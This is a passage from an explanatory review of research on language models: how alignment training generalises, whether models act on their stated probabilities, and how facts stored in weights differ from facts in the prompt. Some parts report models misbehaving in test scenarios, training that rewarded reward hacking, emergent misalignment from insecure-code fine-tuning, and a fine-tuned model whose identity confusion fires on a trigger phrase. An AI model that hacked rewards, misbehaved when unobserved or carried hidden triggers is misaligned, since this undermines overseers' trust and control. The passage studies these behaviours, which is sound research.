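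Training on the advice also generalized better to situations unlike the tests. A model trained on it did best overall on a separate automated audit, while training on imitations of the tests mostly improved the test scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such imitations, almost never misbehaved on one of the tests but still misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than later Claude models did.

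Kutasov and colleagues got similar benefits from documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. A large set of these cut the misconduct rate on one test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about that kind of misconduct. Adding unused software tools to the descriptions of exercises in harmless behavior also helped, which suggests that variety matters even when it has nothing to do with ethics.

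There were still signs that the training's effects were tied to a particular character. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the fictional scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this difference persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model that fully identified itself with Claude should answer both questions the same way.

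### What decides whether training spreads

Kutasov and colleagues' documents improved the model's conduct, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny's documents did not protect the model from the effects of later reinforcement learning. These results are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behavior in the later training, which reinforced what the documents had taught, while Jose and Stastny rewarded hacking, which the model already associated with misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to reduce the risk of a model learning to hack in training that encourages it.

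The evidence on documents about AI in general is mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems, and found that discussion of AI contributes to misalignment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that adding the same documents about misaligned AI between pretraining and later training worsened alignment on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had also learned to reason in writing. The effect also did not carry over to more realistic conversations and tasks, where models trained on documents about aligned systems scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned ones.

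Anthropic's own assessment has also become more cautious. In December 2026, seven months after the company published *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote in its *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment about the company's experience, not a measured rate. The interpretability team now gives predicting how training will affect a model's alignment as one reason for its work.

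Some conditions for spreading have experimental support. Explanations helped more than bare examples in Kutasov and colleagues' tests. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, an existing association influenced later behavior more than a recently implanted opinion did. A broader conjecture is that training spreads when one underlying trait would make all the examples more probable. This fits both City 50337 and insecure code, but it is hard to use to predict which trait a model will pick up. Terry's prediction about sports fans, for example, failed.

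Removing the obvious examples of a trait from training data doesn't reliably stop the trait from spreading. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied behaviors that a version of Google's Gemini had learned from fine-tuning, including confusion about the date. They traced this confusion largely to the "teacher" model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts from the training data did not. Engels and Nanda list seven hypotheses about why filtering fails, one of which is that a model's answers can transmit traits unrelated to their content. They have not found which features of the data transmit the behavior, so developers still can't reliably tell from inspecting the training text what else a model will learn from it.

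## Whether models act on the beliefs they state

Fine-tuning can change a model unintentionally, so it may be the reason a fine-tuned model says one thing and does another. Several groups have tested released models without inserting any facts into them. They usually ask a model how probable something is, then give it a decision that depends on that probability.

### Updating and betting

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first looked at how models revise a belief. Using 767 patient records, they showed a model some of a patient's measurements, $X$, and obtained its probability $p_1$ that the patient had diabetes. Then they revealed the remaining measurements, $E$, and obtained a new probability. They also asked how likely $E$ would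 be if the patient had diabetes ($D$) and if not ($\neg D$). Bayes' theorem then determines what the new probability should have been:

$$p_2^* = \frac{P(E\mid D,X)\,p_1}{P(E\mid D,X)\,p_1 + P(E\mid \neg D,X)\,(1-p_1)}.$$

A model that starts at 20% and considers the new measurements three times as likely in a diabetic patient should move to about 43%.

According to the abstract, the models' actual answers differed from $p_2^*$ by up to 30% on average. The body of the paper gives mean squared differences of 0.06 to 0.25, whose square roots are about 24 to 50 percentage points. Squaring gives large differences more weight, which may explain why this range extends above 30. For every model except GPT-4o, the revised probability also predicted the true diagnosis less accurately than the original one, even though the model had more information by then.

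The question format may be partly responsible. The models had to answer with just T or F, and the researchers calculated the probability from the network's output. It also seems harder to judge the likelihood of an exact set of measurements than the risk of diabetes.

The betting test used 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, and the market put the probability of Yes at 0.454. Suppose a model believes the probability is 0.554 and has $100. In one version of the test, the prompt told the model to maximize the expected logarithm of its money. With belief $p$ and market probability $m < p$, the best fraction to bet on Yes is

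$$f = \frac{p-m}{1-m} = \frac{0.554-0.454}{1-0.454} \approx 0.183,$$

or $18.30. By the model's own estimate, this bet gains about $4 on average, while the same amount on No loses about $3.35.

Each model bet on the side its stated probability favored at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it in a majority of cases. GPT-4o and both Gemini models had bet perfectly on a fair coin at mispriced odds, so they could do the calculation. Each model also usually chose the same side when told to maximize its expected money instead of the expected logarithm of its money, so the bets weren't random.

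Unlike the other condition, the betting prompt showed the market price and asked the model to form an estimate before betting. A sensible forecaster might lower its estimate from 0.554 toward the market's 0.454, but that would only justify a smaller bet on Yes. It would have a reason to bet on No only if its estimate fell below the market price.

Models that forecast better didn't reliably bet more consistently. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the events it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Across the seven models, better accuracy and better calibration on the diabetes task each had a rank correlation of 0.96 with more consistent updating. The correlation between better calibration and more consistent betting ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on how the researchers measured the models' beliefs and which goal the prompt set. Seven models are too few to give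 these figures much weight.

The way researchers measure confidence can even reverse a result. Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. They scored this from −1 for perfect inconsistency to 1 for perfect consistency. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when they measured its confidence by the probabilities of T and F, and 0.64 when they measured it by how often the model repeated the same answer. The researchers acknowledge that some of the mismatches they found may come from measuring confidence poorly.

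### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether one hidden number, the degree of belief, can predict a model's many different answers about the same case, rather than treating any single answer as the model's belief. If the number can predict them, describing the model as having a belief is useful, even if each answer expresses that belief imprecisely.

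One study tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range of probabilities and on a five-point verbal scale. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

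Twelve of the decisions came in equivalent sets of three. For example, one prompt said to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. Another said that missing a case was twice as costly as screening a healthy person, and a third offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. With $r$ points to win and one to lose, the bet is worth taking when

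$$rp - (1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{r+1},$$

which is 33.3% for $r=2$. A model with a settled belief that follows its instructions should answer all three the same way.

If $z$ is the degree of belief, the statistical model for a yes-or-no decision $j$ is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j>0.$$

A stronger belief must make "yes" more likely. Together, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine how strong the belief must be before the model acts and how sharply its behavior changes at that point. Smolin and Wilder estimated them from one group of cases. For new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three probability answers alone and predicted all 13 decisions. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions alone and predicted the probability answers.

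The predictions were scored by concordance, which is how often they put a pair of cases in the right order when the model behaved differently in the two. Guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the single numerical probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

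The stronger models also came closer to applying the rule in the prompt. Weaker models often required a higher probability when a prompt presented the decision as a bet, but the strongest models largely did not. Predictions for the strongest models stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the statistical model to two domains and two ways of posing the decision, then tested it on the third of each.

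Some of the disagreement with Pal and colleagues comes from differences in the models tested. The strongest in the later study include GPT-5.6 Terra, which is much newer than GPT-4o, and the weaker ones had problems like those that Pal and colleagues found. The studies also measure different things. Suppose the market price is 0.454 and a model bets on Yes only if its belief is above 0.6. Whenever its belief is between those numbers, it bets on the wrong side, which Pal and colleagues would count as inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder's main test would instead estimate a threshold of 0.6 and predict every bet correctly. Smolin and Wilder's prompts also asked for reasoning before every answer, while many of Pal and colleagues' probabilities came from a single character. Giving Pal and colleagues' betting test to GPT-5.6 Terra would help show how much of the disagreement is due to the models.

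The high concordance is evidence that one assessment can guide many decisions, as premise 3 of the integrated-agent argument requires. The evidence covers only single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, and the details of each case were in the prompt, so the models didn't have to retrieve them from their weights. A model could also score well by responding to the same obvious features each time, such as a patient's age. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

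### What a stated probability leaves out

A model may also use information in its decisions that its stated probability doesn't reflect. Suppose it gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only one group. If the disease turns out to be more common in that group, the model used information in its diagnoses that it left out of the probability.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test for this directly. Let $\theta$ be the true diagnosis, $a$ the model's decision and $p$ its stated probability. If $p$ contains everything the model used that bears on the diagnosis, then

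$$P(\theta \mid p, a) = P(\theta \mid p),$$

so the decision adds nothing. Their other test checks whether a higher stated probability moves the model toward decisions that make more sense if the patient has the disease. Neither test assumes how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm. Pal and colleagues had to specify a goal for the bets, so a model pursuing some other goal would have looked inconsistent.

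The researchers tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of task and model setup failed the first test because the decisions contained some extra information about the diagnosis, though usually only a little. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 and by 15% for Llama, and the improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed the second test.

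These results agree more closely with Smolin and Wilder's than the papers' titles suggest. In the stronger models, stated probabilities were a good but incomplete summary of what guided the decisions. But the models' answers often violated the rule that a patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks in each possible subgroup, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to it. Yamin and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of incoherence, since someone can act faithfully on beliefs that are inconsistent with each other.

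Models can also fail in the reverse way, by reporting a fact and then ignoring it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid to collect a key and open a door. In three examples they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still chose to move that way. The map was in the prompt each time, so this is a simple failure of the action test.

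They also measured the mismatch between belief and action without relying on the model's reports. They estimated where the model believed it was from its internal activity, and how much it valued each position from its choices. The belief-action gap is the value it lost by not making the best move given those estimates. Over 3,194 moves, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The model's position was harder to detect in its internal activity after reasoning, so better knowledge of where it was doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

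The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimates of value were poor. They predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from errors in these estimates. The three reported collisions don't depend on the estimates, but they are only three cases.

### How much depends on the reasoning text

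A model can give different probabilities for the same case because its reasoning differs from one attempt to the next. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each case. They then sampled five probabilities following each passage. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between passages on the same case and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance among answers that follow the same passage, the share due to the reasoning text is

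$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

For both models, about half of the variation in stated probabilities on the same case typically came from which reasoning text the model happened to write. This share doesn't measure how much the probabilities varied overall, and neither model was among the strongest in the study.

A model's reasoning can differ between conversations, which affects how to interpret mismatches between its answers. If a model states a probability of 48% in one conversation and its reasoning leads it to 43% in another, it will bet on different sides of a market price of 45.4%, but each bet could be consistent with the reasoning just before it. Answers were generally easier to predict from other answers that followed the same reasoning, although answers that followed different reasoning still helped. It is therefore unclear whether the belief belongs to the model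 or to the particular conversation.

A belief that the model never writes down may be even less stable. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of twenty questions. A model secretly chose one of ten numbers or one of ten named things, then answered another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen, so its reply never appeared in the original conversation.

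The models' chosen target changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o named a new target after 43% of turns in the number game and 23% in the game with named things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so after every turn in the number game and 12% of turns in the other. But GPT-4o's answers to the other player never contradicted one another, because each new target fitted its earlier answers. Letting models reason did not reliably prevent the changes, but they stopped when the researchers put the chosen target in the context.

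These models are old, and the results may show a lack of memory more than a conflict between beliefs. A network could in principle keep a secret choice in its internal activity, but ordinary training to predict text does little to encourage this. The network can play a valid game without choosing a target at the start, by working out a suitable one when asked. Fine-tuning a Qwen model to keep its probabilities close to those at the start of the game cut the target's rate of change from 37% to 14%, but the target still changed at least once in 95% of games.

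### Contradictions between repeated answers

A model can give different answers to the same question without being incoherent. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that the question may be ambiguous, so that the model interprets it differently each time, or the model may be indifferent between the options and have to pick one.

They wrote 175 questions to exclude both explanations. The questions are short and have one natural reading, to avoid ambiguity, and have high stakes or a clearly desirable answer, to avoid indifference. In one, a user who has had four beers in two hours and feels fine asks the model to agree that it is safe to drive home. Answers were open-ended, so a model could respond that a question was unclear or that it had no preference, and doing so every time counted as consistent.

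The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted them into groups, putting answers together if one agent could sincerely give all of them. With a fraction $p_k$ of the answers in group $k$, the measure of inconsistency is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

It is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible, about 0.20 nats if one contradicts the other 19, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two positions. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.)

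Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged only 0.06 nats, about what a model would score if one answer disagreed with the rest on three questions in every ten. The judge's groupings changed little when the researchers shuffled the answers or used a much smaller judge, and they were exactly right on test sets with known contradictions.

Narrow fine-tuning made models much less consistent. A GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code, the kind of training that produces emergent misalignment, scored 0.89 nats. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. Another model, trained on harmless-looking details that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. It is therefore hard to say that the model had adopted Hitler's identity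 rather than just bringing him up in any context.

Graham and colleagues found that adding written reasoning to the training answers helped but didn't restore the models' original consistency. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data did restore it in the two models they tried it on, both trained on politically slanted answers about economics. They didn't test this mixture on the insecure-code model. A version of the Hitler model trained mostly on ordinary text still confused itself with the user whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

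Lower ability could explain some of the inconsistency. On a mathematics test, the insecure-code model's score fell from 94% to 78%, and the score of a model fine-tuned on reward hacking fell to 74%. But most of the other fine-tuned models kept their mathematical ability and still contradicted themselves more than the frontier models.

The questions and scoring were the same, so the large difference between released and fine-tuned models comes from the models themselves. The results differ from Smolin and Wilder's varying probabilities mainly because Graham and colleagues deliberately excluded the uncertain cases on which a reasonable agent might hesitate. They don't claim to have proved that frontier models are coherent. Their questions cover subjects on which companies train models to give particular answers, and their test compares a model's statements with its other statements, not with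 its actions.

### Does coherence fall with scale?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, come to a more worrying conclusion about larger models. They divide a model's error into bias, which is a consistent tendency toward the wrong result, and variance, which is inconsistency between attempts. Their measure of "error-incoherence" is

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

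The researchers wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell on easy questions as the models got larger but rose, somewhat noisily, on the hardest ones. In the frontier models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, it rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The researchers expect that advanced systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

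Graham and colleagues object that the measure can rise while a model becomes more consistent. In the multiple-choice tests behind the findings on model size, the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. The example below illustrates the objection with models that each answer two questions ten times.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Unusual answers | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
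|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Right 8 times | Same wrong answer 10 times | 2 | 12 | 0.17 |
| Larger | Right 9 times | Right 10 times | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The larger model is more accurate and changes its answer less often, but gets the worst possible score. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagreed. Larger models were more consistent by all four measures in three model families, even on the hardest questions.

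Both groups used the same data, so this part of the disagreement is about the measure. The ratio describes what kind of errors remain. It can rise while total error falls, as Hägele and colleagues note, so a higher ratio doesn't show that larger models contradict themselves more often. A higher share of erratic errors would still matter to someone planning for AI accidents, but it is weak evidence that a larger model is less of a single agent.

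Their finding about longer reasoning is harder to dismiss. They also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question and found more error-incoherence in the longer ones. Because accuracy was similar, error-incoherence could be higher only if the answers were more scattered. Longer reasoning may not cause the scatter, though, since a model may reason longer on attempts that are already going badly. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases.

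### Stated preferences and effort

Models can also state preferences consistently without acting on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. They used these choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome, and the estimates predicted about 94% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

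If the models wanted the outcomes they ranked higher, they might be expected to write better when one was at stake. Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred those entries 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, since judges preferred their entries 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. A prize could also lower quality. When winning would fund something harmful, judges preferred the entry over one with no prize only 40.5% of the time.

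The models' rankings were therefore coherent but didn't affect the quality of their work. This counts against treating a value $U(s)$ estimated from choices as a goal that governs everything a model does. The models may have had real preferences that didn't influence their writing, or they may have been nearly indifferent and picked an outcome only because the question required it. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o had appeared to value some nationalities above others, but always chose a neutral option when the researchers offered one. Zhou and Ackerman's results don't distinguish between these explanations, and the models may also not have believed that the imaginary sponsor would pay.

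## Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the context

Models playing twenty questions kept changing their secret target until researchers put it in the context. Most of the failures in earlier sections also lessen when the relevant fact is in the context. Berglund and colleagues' models could reverse almost any statement in the prompt, and Balesni and colleagues' models could usually combine two invented facts after writing out the first, which put it in the context. The same network handles the fact whether it is stored in the weights or given in the context, so the difference must lie in how the network accesses it.

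### How the network reaches a fact

For a fact in the prompt, the network uses attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it. In every layer, the network gives token $i$ a query vector $q_i$, and gives each token $j$ up to that point a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Token $i$ then receives

$$\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i^\top k_l/\sqrt d)},$$

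where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The shares $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1, and the network works them out afresh for each text.

Suppose the text is "Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle?" When the network processes the first "Aristotle", it can attend to the words before it, so its representation of that token can include who taught him. When it reaches the second "Aristotle", it can match it to the first and retrieve that information. If the question is "Who did Plato teach?", the network can match on "Plato" instead, so the fact is equally accessible for either question.

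A fact in the weights has no token to attend to. The network can retrieve it only by getting into an internal state similar to the one in which it learned the fact, so it needs a cue like those in its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li found a neat example in their invented biographies, which gave birth dates in the American order, such as "October 2, 1996". Models that could state a person's full date of birth often couldn't give the year alone. Training had raised

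$$\log p_\theta(\text{1996} \mid \text{name},\ \text{"October 2,"}),$$

so the month and day were part of the cue for the year.

Large models depend on cues too. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts in their test, meaning that they could complete the original passage. Yet for roughly a quarter to a third of facts, the same models could not reliably answer all four short questions without reasoning. The models may also have guessed some completions from the passages, which were about 100 words long. But obscure facts show the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. The training data presumably states an obscure fact in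 fewer wordings, so fewer questions resemble one the model was trained on.

Facts in the weights are also harder to combine than facts in the prompt, because a particular fact may be available only in some layers. The network represents the words of a prompt in every layer and can use them in early or late layers.

### The same facts in both places

A fair comparison of the two kinds of knowledge requires giving a model the same information both ways. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either put a set of training documents in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them, then checked which of several possible answers it assigned the highest probability. The options did not appear in the prompt, so the model couldn't check each one in the forward direction,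 as it can in an ordinary multiple-choice test.

| Training material | What the test required | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities, name first | The name, given the description | Near-perfect | Near zero |
| 100 comparisons between nonsense creatures | The comparison in reverse | Better than fine-tuning | Weaker |
| 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | How troff and yomp are related | Much better than fine-tuning | Somewhat above chance |
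| 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories | Reversals and two-step inferences | Moderately better than fine-tuning | Above chance on reversals |

The near-zero score on celebrities is below chance, since there were only four names to choose from. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce, regardless of the description. The low score therefore reflects a bias toward familiar outputs as well as a missing link from description to name.

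The invented categories had the same structure as real ones, with nonsense words in place of the real terms. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and "warm-blooded" became "rony". A model that read that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony should conclude that gruds are rony. Fine-tuning did better on reversals here than on those about the celebrities, probably because other facts pointed to the same answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings has some reason to associate them with birds, even if no sentence says "eagles are a type of bird". A model can therefore use other facts to answer a reversed question correctly, without reversing the original statement.

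Models sometimes failed even with the facts in the prompt. When the documents mentioned a category only once, to name the larger category it belonged to, the model had great difficulty inferring its other properties, and putting the documents in the prompt hardly helped. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words substantially lowered the in-context score. On some tests, including the two-step inferences, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

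The amounts of text were also unequal for the largest datasets, where the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt because longer prompts confused the model. The documents repeated many facts, so the model probably missed little, and any missing information would have lowered the prompt's results. A bigger limitation is that all the experiments used versions of one model, which is now old.

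### Adding the inferences to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues used the model's ability to reason in context to improve its fine-tuning. They gave a model one sentence at a time and asked it to rephrase and reverse each one, so "trillips are taller than zax" also yielded "zax are shorter than trillips". They also put the whole training set in the prompt and asked for everything that followed from one chosen document combined with the rest. They added all these inferences to the training data and fine-tuned on it. The fine-tuned model did about as well on the reversed celebrity questions as the model with the documents in its prompt, and often did better on the invented categories.

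This works because the reversed sentence adds the term that was missing from the training objective. The model draws the inference once, in context, where this is easy, and fine-tuning stores the conclusion. The extra computation makes information already in the training data easier to retrieve, without adding any new information about the world.

This explanation also fits the finding that the added text helped more when the researchers split documents into single sentences and trained on each separately. When a document states a fact and then restates it, the first version makes the second easy to predict, so training on the restatement changes the weights only slightly.

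Adding inferences to the training data helps only with the facts those inferences cover. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate sets of invented categories and added inferences for only one of them. On the other set, the model did no better than a model trained without any added inferences. It had learned more facts, but not how to draw such conclusions from facts in its weights.

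### Latent learning and retrieval

A developer who adds inferences to the training data also has to guess which ones will be useful. Animals seem able to put off deciding what is useful. In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists found that rats that weren't hungry explored a maze and ignored the food in it, but went straight to the food if they were hungry on a later visit. They called this latent learning, which means learning something that has no immediate use but may be useful later.

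*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that neural networks mostly lack this ability and that the reversal curse is one result. Training a network to do one task with a text generally doesn't teach it to do a different task with the same text, even if it could easily do so with the text in front of it. In the reversal curse, a network trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" learns to answer whom Plato taught, but generally not who taught Aristotle.

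In their most revealing test, they trained small transformers from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each of which translates 40 symbols into other symbols. Some documents defined a codebook by listing its pairs, and others used it to encode a message. For certain codebooks, some pairs appeared only in the definitions. The trained models could recite these pairs, and could encode messages with them when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition, they almost always failed to encode the pairs correctly. Encoding uses each pair in the same direction as the definition does, so the reversal curse can't be the cause.

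As a remedy, the researchers gave models a memory of past documents. During both training and testing, they placed an earlier document with the needed information at the start of the context, along with some irrelevant ones. These models did very well on the hidden codebook pairs and on reversed facts. Irrelevant documents alone helped little, so the improvement did not come from the extra text itself. Retrieval also helped agents in simulated mazes find objects that they had often passed but never had to look for, though they were still far from perfect.

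Retrieval depended on a skill that the models had to learn separately. Some training documents stated a fact in both directions, which gave the models practice in reversing facts in context. Without these documents, models scored only about 12% on the reversed facts, even with the right document in context. A similar change to the codebook data left models at about 6%. Models' ability to use in-context knowledge flexibly therefore comes partly from training. Ordinary text probably gives large models plenty of practice, since articles often restate a fact in a different order.

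The researchers chose the documents themselves, so the experiments don't test the hardest part, which is finding the right ones. Practical systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Reversal doesn't affect an ordinary text search, since a search for "Aristotle" finds the sentence whether his name comes first or last. But the search can miss a document that is relevant only through an intermediate fact. For example, a search for the ferry's Sunday timetable may not find the notice about the bridge.

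Networks do sometimes draw conclusions from their training text without retrieval. In one experiment, models learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When playing Latent's AI, they could sometimes answer in German. *Latent learning* suggests that simple associations could explain this, and notes that success rates in such experiments are usually low. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment with numbered cities, by contrast, identifying City 50337 as Paris would have helped the model during training, so the conclusion was not latent in this sense.

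### How a written step repairs a two-hop failure

A chain of thought is a simple form of retrieval in which the text comes from the model's own weights. For example, a model could use one to answer Balesni and colleagues' question about the city where Russ's spouse was born.

1. The question mentions Russ and his spouse, a cue much like the training sentences about his marriage. The network retrieves "Hay".
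2. The model writes "Russ is married to Hay", so the network can now read "Hay" as an ordinary input, starting from the bottom layer.
3. The model begins a sentence about where Hay was born. This is the cue it learned for the second fact, and every layer is available for finding it, so it retrieves "Showing".

Each step needs only a link that the model learned in training. If the model recalls each fact correctly with probability 0.9, and errors are independent, the two-step chain succeeds with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. An answer given without intermediate steps can be no better than chance even when the model recalls both facts perfectly.

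Allen-Zhu and Li measured the difference for questions that require a simple operation on one stored fact. They took models that could state people's birth months almost perfectly and fine-tuned them on 10,000 people to say whether the month was even-numbered. Models trained only on direct answers were right 75.9% of the time on new people, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained to write out the month first were right 94.2% of the time. Another task was to say which of two people had studied the "luckier" subject, according to an invented ranking of 100 subjects. After training on 50,000 people, models were right 53.9% of the time when they answered directly and 99.6% when they wrote out the subjects first.

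Training with written steps did little to improve answers given without them. On the subject ranking, models trained both with and without written steps still scored only 55.0% when they had to answer directly. The difficulty in such tasks was in computing with a fact that was still in the weights, not in the arithmetic, since GPT-4 could say whether the sum of two small numbers in its prompt was even without writing down the sum.

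Writing can also help a model recall a single fact, even when it has no facts to combine. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash who the tenth king of Nepal was. It gave a wrong name when it answered directly. When it could reason first, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave it the list of kings from its own reasoning, without the statement that identified the tenth, and it still answered correctly. It named the seventh king when they gave it meaningless filler of the same length instead.

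They call this effect factual priming, because related facts serve as additional cues. Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Filler never matched real reasoning when they allowed many attempts at each question. On the first set, adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

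A false fact in the model's reasoning can also cue a wrong answer. On the first set of questions, the model's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checkable facts in its reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which accounts for part of this difference. But when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, those with false facts still tended to be wrong more often.

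### When no cue leads to the fact

A written step helps only if something in the question, or in what the model has already written, leads to the right fact. Suppose a model has learned who directed *A Journey Through Time* only from sentences that start with the name Daphne Barrington. When asked who directed the film, it can write down everything it associates with the film and still not produce her name, unless something other than the film leads to it.

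Chaudhry and colleagues tried to teach a model to search its memory for facts it had learned. After fine-tuning it on invented facts, they showed it a few examples of reasoning that searches memory, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. On questions that require chaining two facts, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It did nearly as well on a second set of categories where it had not been trained to search, so it had learned a general method, unlike the model trained only on added inferences.

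Reversals with no alternative route were much harder. The researchers asked models to name Berglund and colleagues' celebrities from their descriptions. Ordinary fine-tuning failed completely, even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model had some success, but it answered few questions correctly on its first attempt and did much worse than a model with the facts in its prompt.

In one successful attempt, the model was asked which free diver swam with the Kraken. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect and rejected her, then recalled that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards and rejected her too, and continued through the other celebrities. Bayes' theorem suggests this search through known names, in which each check goes from name to description. The model sometimes returned to people it had already ruled out.

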